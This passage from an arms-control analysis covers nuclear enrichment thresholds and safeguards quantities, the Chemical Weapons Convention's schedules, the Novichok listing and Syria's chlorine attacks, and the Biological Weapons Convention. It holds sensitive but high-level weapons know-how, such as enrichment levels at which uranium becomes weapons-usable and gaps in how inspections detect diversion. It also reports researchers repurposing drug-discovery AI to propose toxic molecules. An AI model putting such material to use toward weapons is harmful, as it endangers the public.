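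The IAEA's regular budget for verification was losing purchasing power before any such expansion. Between 2019 and 2023 it grew by 12.5% while euro-area prices rose by 17.6%, a real fall of about 4%. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026. The secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with inflation, but member states froze the overall budget in cash terms, cutting €51 million from the proposal over two years. The same document reports that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards are at record levels.

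The United States and China, which together owe about 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, have also increasingly delayed their payments, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 its director general warned that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

The IAEA's regular budget mainly protects the inspections it is legally bound to carry out. For new methods and instruments, the agency depends heavily on donations of money, equipment and staff. Findlay found that the plans for 2025 had no regular funding for more than €10 million of safeguards instruments and related services, or for about €550,000 of work on developing inspection approaches. The section that works out how to inspect new kinds of reactor has had trouble filling its regular posts and relies partly on experts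 paid by their own governments.

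## Disputes over the nuclear thresholds

The 1956 definition of nuclear material sets no quantities, so inspectors and regulators have to set the enrichment at which uranium becomes a weapons material and the size of loss that should cause alarm. Physics narrows each number to a range. Officials choose a value within it, partly because of cost and diplomacy, and that value can stay in the rules long after experts begin to doubt it.

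### How 20% became the line

The IAEA's 20% boundary between low and high enriched uranium matters more than it used to because many developers of new reactors want fuel enriched to just below it. The industry calls this fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Definitions of HALEU start at 5% or 10%, and all stop short of 20%. Most designers who need it prefer 19.75%.

Ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 3% to 5%, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction in any amount. Above about 6%, an explosion is possible in principle, but just above that level it would take far too much uranium to make a weapon. The amount needed falls steadily as enrichment rises, with no sudden drop at 20% or anywhere else. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how large and awkward a weapon one considers practical.

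American officials faced this choice in 1954, when the United States was about to export research reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials post *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* quotes Lawrence Hafstad's advice to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad reported Los Alamos's view that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and he advised against exporting anything enriched above 20%. Between those levels, he recommended limiting each country's holdings to an amount that fell from 100 kilograms at 10% to 31 kilograms at 20%.

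The United States followed this advice at first but later dropped the limit on quantity. The IAEA eventually classified all uranium below 20% as indirect use material, regardless of how much a country has. A single reactor with a ton of 19.75% fuel would exceed Hafstad's limit by a factor of about thirty.

Even the 20% ceiling did not hold during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to win allies, and exported fuel enriched above 90% to about forty countries. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, governments revived the ceiling for new exports. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had supplied so that they used 19.75% fuel. The conversions removed much dangerous material, but they probably also strengthened the belief that anything under 20% was safe.

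American security rules against theft also came to rely on enrichment alone. In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) write that after a study in the 1960s, the commission exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%, for reasons that are still classified. They suggest that regulators saw little risk because research reactors used so little HALEU, and because an industry panel expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a far better bomb material.

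### The proposal to lower it

Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who co-founded the International Panel on Fissile Materials, wrote the article with three others. They argue that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that one of the new reactors might contain enough for a bomb. The U.S. government was funding more than ten reactor designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. They warn that if this fuel became standard, countries that had it would be "only days away from a bomb".

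Kemp and colleagues propose limiting fuel for power reactors to 10% or 12% enrichment. If governments allow higher enrichments, they recommend guarding large amounts as strictly as highly enriched uranium. At present HALEU never rises above Category II, where the aim is to detect a theft early rather than to prevent it, as in Category I. They also ask Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review.

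In an open letter to *Science*, the American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It called the phrase about being days from a bomb inflammatory and unsupported, and said that some reactor fuels would be impossible to turn into a weapon. It objected mainly to the United States changing the 20% limit on its own, arguing that the limit came out of international work through the IAEA and that any revision should too.

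The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from reactors that held small amounts. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that three of the article's authors made this point in a later exchange of letters in *Science*. They added that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the United States had previously helped set international standards by doing the early studies. They are right about theft, since a government can tighten its own guard rules without anyone's permission. But if only the United States lowered the line in the IAEA's classification, inspectors elsewhere would still use 20%.

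Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, make a stronger technical objection. The *Science* article estimated the power of a HALEU weapon with a simple formula that, they argue, was never meant for such material. The article also cites 1984 congressional testimony by J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, as confirming that uranium is usable in a weapon down to 10%. Cosgrove and Read checked the testimony and found that Mark had called such a weapon "possible on paper to imagine" and the penalties "quite tremendous". As far as they know, no laboratory has tested one.

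Cosgrove and Read also think the *Science* article greatly understates the effects of a lower limit. It predicts "only modest economic consequences" for many designs, but they traced this claim to a workshop on very small reactors, whose findings do not carry over to other kinds. Some small reactors could not run on fuel enriched to 10%. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need more than 12% if they run on uranium. Their developers would have to abandon them or switch to plutonium, which could make proliferation easier. Cosgrove and Read still consider a new study reasonable, but they object that the article prescribed the result by saying the study should set a lower limit.

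Most of these costs come from the cap on enrichment. Stricter guarding would cost money, but it would not stop a fast reactor from working. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) takes this narrower approach by proposing top-level protection for any amount of HALEU that contains about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235, or about 100 kilograms of uranium at 19.75% enrichment. This would revive the idea behind Hafstad's rule, that the danger depends on quantity as well as enrichment. Lyman grants that public reports from American laboratories describe direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical, though not impossible.

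Forsberg and Kadak (2025) conclude in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* that the coated-grain fuel used in pebble-bed reactors needs no more security when fresh than ordinary reactor fuel does. But they note that a ton of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) contains enough uranium-235 for several weapons if it is enriched further. Much of the dispute has been about whether HALEU would work in a bomb without further enrichment. That question hardly matters for a state with a small hidden enrichment plant, because most of the enrichment work is already done.

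Guards cannot stop a government from diverting its own fuel, so the IAEA's classification matters more for that risk. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of HALEU within a year, the same goal as for 4% fuel. If the IAEA reclassified HALEU as direct use material, the goal for fresh fuel would be one month. The significant quantity would presumably fall from 75 to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a ton of 19.75% fuel would count as nearly eight significant quantities instead of fewer than three.

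### What the United States has done since

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the American nuclear arsenal, answered the *Science* article in January 2025. Its head, Jill Hruby, wrote in a letter (NNSA 2025) that enrichment, quantity, the form of the fuel and the type of reactor all affect the risk, and that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. Hruby left office that month with the change of administration. IPFM reported signs that the study would go ahead anyway, but it is unclear whether it did.

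Regulators have taken a small step to address theft. In June 2026 the NRC proposed security rules that would require stronger protection for HALEU, according to *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lyman works. The group called this provision a bright spot but condemned the rest of the plan for weakening the defense of power plants. The NRC (2026) scheduled a public meeting on the proposal for July.

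Lowering the 20% enrichment threshold is becoming harder. The U.S. Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The 20% threshold is also written into the exemptions of the model safeguards agreement, a 1980 convention on guarding nuclear material, and national regulations. The convention already has a 10% threshold, but it only separates the two lower levels of protection.

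### Are the significant quantities too large?

In 1977, a group of outside experts advising the IAEA recommended the significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium. Cochran (2005) notes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The group had argued in an earlier report that the values for plutonium and high enriched uranium were about eight times too high. Dividing by eight gives 1 kilogram of plutonium and about 3 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics of the values argue that a competent designer needs much less material than a beginner. The IAEA's own definition lends support to this criticism, because it refers to the amount from which an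 explosive "cannot be excluded", which, taken literally, should mean the amount an expert would need.

The values are partly defensible because they allow for processing losses and because they are planning figures, so a state that keeps less than 8 kilograms of plutonium outside its accounts is still breaking its agreement. Another defense is that safeguards exist mainly to stop states from building a first weapon, and a state with no experience would want plenty of material. This argument has weakened as design knowledge and computing tools have spread.

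The cost of inspections is probably a bigger obstacle to change. In the earlier example of 200 one-kilogram cans of plutonium, inspectors who opened 60 had a 94% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. If the significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the state would need to empty only one can, and inspectors who opened 60 would have a 30% chance of detecting the loss. For a 94% chance, they would have to open 188.

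At a large reprocessing plant, more inspection would not be enough to meet the goal. The expected yearly error at Rokkasho, now equal to ten significant quantities, would equal 80 under the lower figure. Inspectors would know as much about the plutonium as before, but they would miss their official goal by a much wider margin. A lower value would reflect the danger more accurately, but it would help only if member states paid for more inspection or accepted limits on plants that nobody can measure well enough.

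Cochran also found an inconsistency in the figure for low enriched uranium. At 20% enrichment, one significant quantity is 375 kilograms of uranium, which contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If a state enriched this further, it would get almost 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or about three significant quantities. The same amount of uranium-235 in natural uranium would yield fewer than two, because much more of it would end up in the waste. The IAEA uses one figure for everything below 20%. This figure is least suitable for HALEU, whose use is expected to grow.

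Cochran also criticized the timing goals. He thought the IAEA's conversion time for metal was reasonable because it fits what Los Alamos achieved in 1945, but he was puzzled that the detection goal is so much longer. Even a ten-day goal would leave too little time for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and the Board to go to the Security Council. No detection goal can solve this problem for material this close to a weapon. The alternative is to keep such material out of national hands, as the planners of 1946 wanted.

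### Neptunium, americium and the power to add materials

The dispute over neptunium and americium, the two by-products that the IAEA's Board considered in 1999, is about the list of materials itself. The Board can add materials, but under paragraph 112 of the model safeguards agreement, an addition made after a state's agreement takes effect applies to that state only if it accepts the change. If the Board had added neptunium, a state that wanted it for a weapon could have refused to account for it.

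The voluntary scheme the Board set up instead has the same weakness but takes much less work. Participating states tell the IAEA about neptunium and americium they have separated or exported. For neptunium, inspectors can also check that a reprocessing plant is running its declared process rather than draw up a material balance in kilograms, because the chemistry determines whether the neptunium leaves with the waste or the product.

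*Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, reports an objection from David Albright, an American physicist who studies proliferation. He warned that a state without nuclear weapons could accumulate significant quantities of both materials in separated form, outside IAEA verification.

The 1956 list omits some materials that might work in a bomb, such as neptunium and americium. This gap is limited, because a state makes these materials by running a reactor on uranium or plutonium and then reprocessing the fuel, and inspectors already watch both steps at declared plants. They lose track of the neptunium only after separation, because it is not entered in the accounts as plutonium is.

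Some parts of the regime are much easier to change than others. The IAEA's Board can update the Additional Protocol's equipment lists on its own, but adding a new material needs each state's consent, which helps to explain why neptunium is still off the materials list. Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes a majority of all parties, including the five recognized nuclear powers and every party that sits on the Board. The significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium, are not in any of these agreements, so the IAEA could revise them without ratification. Legal obstacles therefore cannot explain why they have not changed since 1977.

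The case for leaving neptunium off the list holds only while few plants separate it. WISE reports that separated stocks were growing because of interest in partitioning and transmutation, a plan to extract long-lived elements from nuclear waste and destroy them in reactors. If many countries built such plants, separated neptunium would become an ordinary industrial material, and the Board would have to reassess the risk.

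## How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists with a ban on purpose

Chemical weapons have no essential ingredient in common, as nuclear weapons do in uranium or plutonium. A state that gives up one poison can turn to another, and many of the ingredients also go into plastics, dyes and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, and also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check.

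### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the convention forbids chemical weapons and Article II defines them. In the OPCW's consolidated treaty text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the term covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar one. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

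The Convention permits four groups of purposes: peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

Purpose is hard to prove, so Article II also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the permitted purpose, which outsiders can check against physical evidence. A waterworks with a few tons of chlorine meets this requirement, but a government could not plausibly claim to need a hundred tons of nerve agent to test gas masks.

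New molecules can't make this definition obsolete, because it covers them from the day someone makes them. It also meets the condition of necessity, since every chemical weapon contains a toxic chemical. The difficulty is measurability, because an inspector can identify a chemical but not its owner's intentions, and no inspectorate could visit every building that holds toxic chemicals.

The three lists, called schedules, narrow the search to chemicals and plants that inspectors can realistically cover. The annex that contains them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Companies can lawfully make many of the listed chemicals, and a chemical can be a weapon without being on any schedule.

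### The schedules and their quantities

According to UK government guidance for British companies (2016), the schedules rank chemicals roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose a high risk of such use, and that have little or no other use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A party may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes and a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

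The convention also covers plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are not on any schedule. The UK government notes that these plants are relevant because their equipment is versatile. Reporting rules are stricter for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because many nerve and blister agents contain these elements.

The main thresholds, in metric tons or smaller units per year, are:

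| Class | Example | Site must declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection | all declared sites |
| Schedule 2, specially marked | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 ton |
| Schedule 2, precursors | thiodiglycol | 1 ton | 10 tons |
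| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | many | 200 tons in total | 200 tons in total |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | many pesticides | 30 tons of one chemical | 200 tons of one chemical |

These numbers are meant to separate weapons production from legitimate use by quantity. A research laboratory has no need for a ton of sarin, while a plastics company may need thousands of tons of phosgene. The method works well for chemicals at the top of the table but poorly for those at the bottom, because a dangerous quantity of them is a tiny share of ordinary production.

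Inspection is also much thinner at the bottom. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the OPCW picks sites at random, with some weight for geography and for what it knows about each plant. If a country has declared $n$ such sites, the most inspections it can receive in a year is

$$\min(3 + 0.05n,\ 20)$$

A country with 100 sites gets at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 gets at most 20. In the second country, a typical plant could expect a visit about once in 50 years. Deterrence depends on owners not knowing which year inspectors will come.

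The schedules also give parties some ability to withhold chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Parties may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with these countries, and must get a certificate stating the end use when they export Schedule 3 chemicals to them. These rules put pressure on the few countries that remain outside, but restrict supply very little among members.

### From declaration to inspection

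Suppose a factory that has never made thiodiglycol plans to make 60 tons of it next year, all for ink and dye companies.

Its government must send the OPCW a declaration at least 60 days before the year begins. The declaration gives the plant's location, its main activities, its capacity for making thiodiglycol, the expected amount and the intended uses. It also states whether the equipment makes only this chemical or can switch to others. A second declaration, due within 90 days after the year ends, reports what the factory made and sold. The UK government's guidance on these annual reports, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), states that the duty to declare a Schedule 2 chemical starts at a tenth of the amount that permits inspection. For thiodiglycol these amounts are 1 ton and 10 tons, so the factory is well above both.

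The OPCW must make its first inspection within a year of the first declaration. It chooses the date so that the plant cannot predict it, gives at least 48 hours' notice, and can stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit. The inspectors check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to weapons.

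For the last two, they go through the factory's records much as nuclear inspectors do. If the year began with 5 tons in stock, the plant made 60, customers received 57 and the tanks now hold 7.5, the gap is

$$5 + 60 - 57 - 7.5 = 0.5 \text{ tons}$$

The factory might attribute this to waste or to errors in its flow meters. The convention has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, so inspectors have to judge whether half a ton is worrying. They can also follow the pipes from the raw materials to the storage tanks and take samples to check for scheduled chemicals that the factory didn't declare.

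If the explanation holds up and the samples show nothing unexpected, the inspectors report that the plant's activities are consistent with its declaration. This finding covers only this site during the period they examined, and they don't follow the chemical to its buyers. An ink company that uses 20 tons a year has to make its own declaration and can expect its own inspection, but a dye works that uses 800 kilograms doesn't have to declare its use.

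During the first visit, the inspectors also assess how easily someone could convert the plant to make weapons, which affects how often they return. No Schedule 2 site can receive more than two routine inspections a year.

### Adding the Novichoks

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and was not on any of the convention's schedules at the time. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed a woman.

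The convention already banned the attack, because its general purpose criterion covers any poison. Canada's ambassador said that adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 would make them subject to declaration and verification, according to the Arms Control Association.

The parties could do this without ratifying an amendment. An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single party votes against it at the amendment conference, and every state that votes for it then has to ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure under Article XV. If there is no consensus, a two-thirds vote at the annual Conference of the States Parties is enough, and the change binds all parties, unlike an addition to the IAEA's list of nuclear materials.

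The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018. The dates come mostly from the resulting decision, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019):

| Step | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days | took 59 days |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from the proposal | approved it on day 90 |
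| Any party may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected after 85 days |
| Conference decides | at its next session | adopted it on 27 November 2019 |
| Change takes effect | 180 days after official notice | took effect on 7 June 2020 |

The whole process took 600 days from the proposal and 27 months from the attack. Without Russia's objection, the three fixed periods would have totaled 360 days, so the objection added about eight months.

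Russia called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of its chemicals "theoretical", the Arms Control Association reported. The second complaint had some basis. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the specific examples in the proposal had not appeared in the published literature on Novichoks. Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, explains that the sponsors had described two very broad families of molecules instead of a few known poisons. Even without ring-shaped side groups, one such description allows

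$$880 \times 880 \times 386{,}760 \approx 3 \times 10^{11}$$

structures, since two positions on the molecule can each hold any of 880 groups and a third part can take 386,760 forms. Russia's own proposal covered the same two families with only seven molecules. A broad description leaves a weapon designer less room to escape the list by making a small change, but it may also cover substances that are not very poisonous.

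Russia also proposed three other groups of chemicals. The Executive Council rejected its package of five groups because one did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that group, and the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. Some of the additions are compounds from patents issued to the U.S. Army in the 1980s and are unrelated to Novichoks. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its alternative proposal.

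These were the first chemicals the parties had added since the convention took effect in 1997. They had used the same simplified procedure for a smaller change in 1999, when they relaxed the notice required before shipping tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1. The procedure worked, but governments did not use it on Novichoks for two decades. Most of that delay came before anyone submitted a proposal, even though published accounts had described the Soviet work and the OPCW's scientific advisers had mentioned it in a 2012 report.

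In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. OPCW tests found that it combined features of two of the newly listed groups but fell outside both. Kelle argues this shows that no list will ever be complete, although the schedules are still useful for verification.

Apart from its legal effect, listing a chemical can help laboratories recognize it in samples. After the change, the OPCW added data on some of the newly listed chemicals to its analytical database. But a better list would probably not have prevented any of these poisonings. An assassin needs far less than the 100 grams at which a research laboratory has to declare a Schedule 1 chemical, and inspectors on routine visits look for activity on a much larger scale. In both cases the general purpose criterion made the attack a violation,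 and medical and environmental samples provided the evidence.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine was the first poison gas used on a large scale in the First World War. Companies now make tens of millions of tons of it a year for plastics, medicines and clean drinking water. It is not on any of the convention's schedules, and it falls outside the class of unlisted organic chemicals because it contains no carbon. The OPCW therefore does not routinely inspect chlorine production.

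Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It declared and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. From 2014 onward, OPCW investigators repeatedly found that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in the Syrian war. In a 2023 report, they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government of the time denied it.

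The legal case against Syria over its use of chlorine depended entirely on the general purpose criterion. Dropping the gas on people was enough to make it a chemical weapon, so investigators did not need to show that Syria had exceeded a limit on chlorine or failed to declare it. They used samples, building damage, medical evidence and witnesses to establish what had happened, and other evidence to identify the attacker.

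Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would have helped very little. Two cylinders are a negligible part of any country's supply, so an attacker could take the amount needed from a waterworks without leaving a noticeable gap in the national figures. Ammonium nitrate fertilizer poses a similar problem.

The ban did not stop chemical attacks in Syria, and enforcement was slow. The parties did not give the OPCW a general power to identify those responsible until June 2018. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances".

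### New plants, new agents and AI

The pacing objection applies more directly to the production rules than to the ban, because the rules partly describe equipment. For example, a state's main Schedule 1 plant may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 liters or equipment set up for continuous operation. The size limit makes sense for a plant that works in batches. In newer plants, chemicals can flow continuously through small channels, so equipment size is a much weaker guide to how much a plant can make in a year. The rule against continuous operation deals with this at the declared plant, but a small undeclared plant would be harder to spot than the sprawling factories of the Cold War.

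Inspectors can learn a good deal from equipment that suits only one product. If a plant routinely switches its equipment among many chemicals, they can see what it was making that week but can tell much less about what it could make a month later. Declarations for Schedule 2 plants must state whether the equipment is multipurpose, but those for plants making unlisted chemicals give only general information about the site.

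The rules on unlisted organic chemicals apply to plants that make them "by synthesis", and states have disagreed about whether this includes production by living cells. The OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended that it should. The ban covers toxic chemicals however they are made, so it does not depend on how this question is settled.

The ban itself is weak on drugs that act on the central nervous system, because it permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theater where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. These drugs have important medical uses, and a government could stockpile them while saying they were for the police.

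In December 2021, the parties decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. Russia opposed the decision. The parties clarified which purposes are permitted instead of adding the drugs to a schedule. This is probably the better remedy for chemicals that hospitals use every day. But a vote on interpretation gives inspectors nothing new to count, and it leaves open what happens if a state that voted against it disputes the interpretation.

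AI can propose toxic molecules much faster than governments can list them. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, along with new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

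If even one in a thousand of those predictions were right, an afternoon of computing would have identified 40 new poisons. Amending Schedule 1 took 600 days, so a list of individual molecules cannot keep up. Broad families like those in the 2019 decision would cover variants of known agents, but not a poison with an entirely different structure. Article II would cover any of these poisons as soon as someone made it for use as a weapon.

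A molecular design is also far from a weapon. Someone has to find a way to make the molecule, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it, and keep it stable until use. The experiment tested none of these steps. Controls on precursors and plants still apply to them, but only if the new poison needs monitored precursors. AI that helps with production would therefore weaken the regime more than AI that only suggests molecules.

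The same methods can help defenders. Kelle cites a 2022 study that used machine learning to predict the toxicity of possible Novichoks in order to prepare for unidentified ones. The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board later set up a working group on the subject.

### Declared stockpiles and hidden weapons

The convention's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States last, at a depot in Kentucky. The treaty's original deadline was April 2007, so the work took 16 years longer than planned.

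Old chemical weapons are an easy case for inspectors. A shell filled with sarin has no peaceful use, so inspectors don't have to determine its purpose. They can count the shells, seal the store and watch the destruction. Verification relied almost entirely on declarations and on-site inspection, and changes in technology hardly mattered.

The figure of 72,304 tons depends on what states chose to declare. To look for anything undeclared, the negotiators created challenge inspections, which any party can request at any place in another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although the Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. The state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then take up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and another 72 to negotiate the boundary. Meanwhile, it must record vehicles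 leaving the site and, once the inspectors arrive, let them monitor the exits.

No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. After the Navalny poisoning, 45 states sent Russia written questions in October 2021. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. He doubts a challenge inspection could have established who was responsible and expects it would have divided the parties further. An inspection that finds nothing can also embarrass the government that requested it and make the accused state look innocent. Governments may therefore need to be almost certain before they request a challenge inspection, even though these inspections are meant for cases of doubt.

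Syria was such a case for more than a decade. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that from 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the Assad government's declaration was accurate or complete. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The OPCW reported the find in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

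Syria's representative told the UN Security Council that by early June the country had hosted 32 visits by OPCW inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of records. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. France said the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden program.

The OPCW had established through repeated questions that something was missing, much as nuclear inspectors can from a gap in an account, but the answers did not show where it was. As in Iraq in 1991, inspectors found the hidden part only after political events gave them access. Sarin had been on Schedule 1 from the beginning, so a longer schedule would not have helped.

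The convention requires a state to declare and destroy any weapons it discovers later, and Syria has begun to do so. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in the country since 2014. Syria said in October that it had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old program, according to the Syrian state news agency's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). The OPCW has more sites to inspect, and Denmark warned the Security Council in June that security conditions and the number of possible locations would make the work difficult.

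## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no material to count

A factory that holds 60 tons of thiodiglycol on Monday still holds 60 tons on Friday unless someone has moved it, used it or made more. Germs multiply on their own. If a bacterium divides every half hour, the number of cells that descend from it after $t$ hours is

$$N = 2^{2t}$$

After 25 hours there would be about $10^{15}$ cells, which would weigh about a kilogram at roughly a trillionth of a gram each. Real cultures slow down as food runs short and waste builds up, but a state that wants a biological weapon can still start from a sample too small to see.

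This ruins the material balance, because the accounts would need an extra term for growth:

$$S_1 = S_0 + A - R + G$$

The new term, $G$, is growth minus deaths, and the other symbols mean the same as in the nuclear accounts. The accounts for a molten salt reactor include a similar term, but physics limits how much plutonium the reactor can make. Growth can multiply an opening stock of bacteria a trillionfold, and an hour in a sterilizer can reduce it to zero. Almost any closing stock is therefore compatible with any opening stock, as it would be for copies of an AI model, so inspectors can conclude nothing from a missing gram.

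Biology does badly on the other conditions too. Past weapons programs used bacteria, viruses and toxins, which have no ingredient in common. Nobody can withhold anthrax bacteria, because they live in soil and kill livestock on every inhabited continent. Tanks that can grow germs for a weapon are also used to make vaccines and beer. Biology also has no threshold quantity like the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. A few infections could start an epidemic of a disease that spreads between people, but anthrax rarely spreads that way, so an attack on a large area takes much more of it.

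Toxins, which are poisons that living things make, are a partial exception. They don't reproduce, so an inspector can weigh them. Two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, are also on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A ban without a list

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't list specific agents or set amounts. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted the same test, known as the general purpose criterion, but they supplemented it with schedules of chemicals, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

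Like the chemical ban, Article I covers new inventions, because it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In August 2026 the diplomat chairing talks on the convention cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to researcher Richard Guthrie's daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Developing such a virus as a weapon would already break the convention.

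The negotiators left inspections out of the convention partly because they thought germs made poor weapons. The United States had given up its biological arsenal in 1969, and many military officers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favor.

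### The Soviet program and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, yet it broke the treaty on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made some real medicines but also developed weapons. Biopreparat and military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax did occur in the region's livestock, and several Western scientists found the explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for banning biological weapons.

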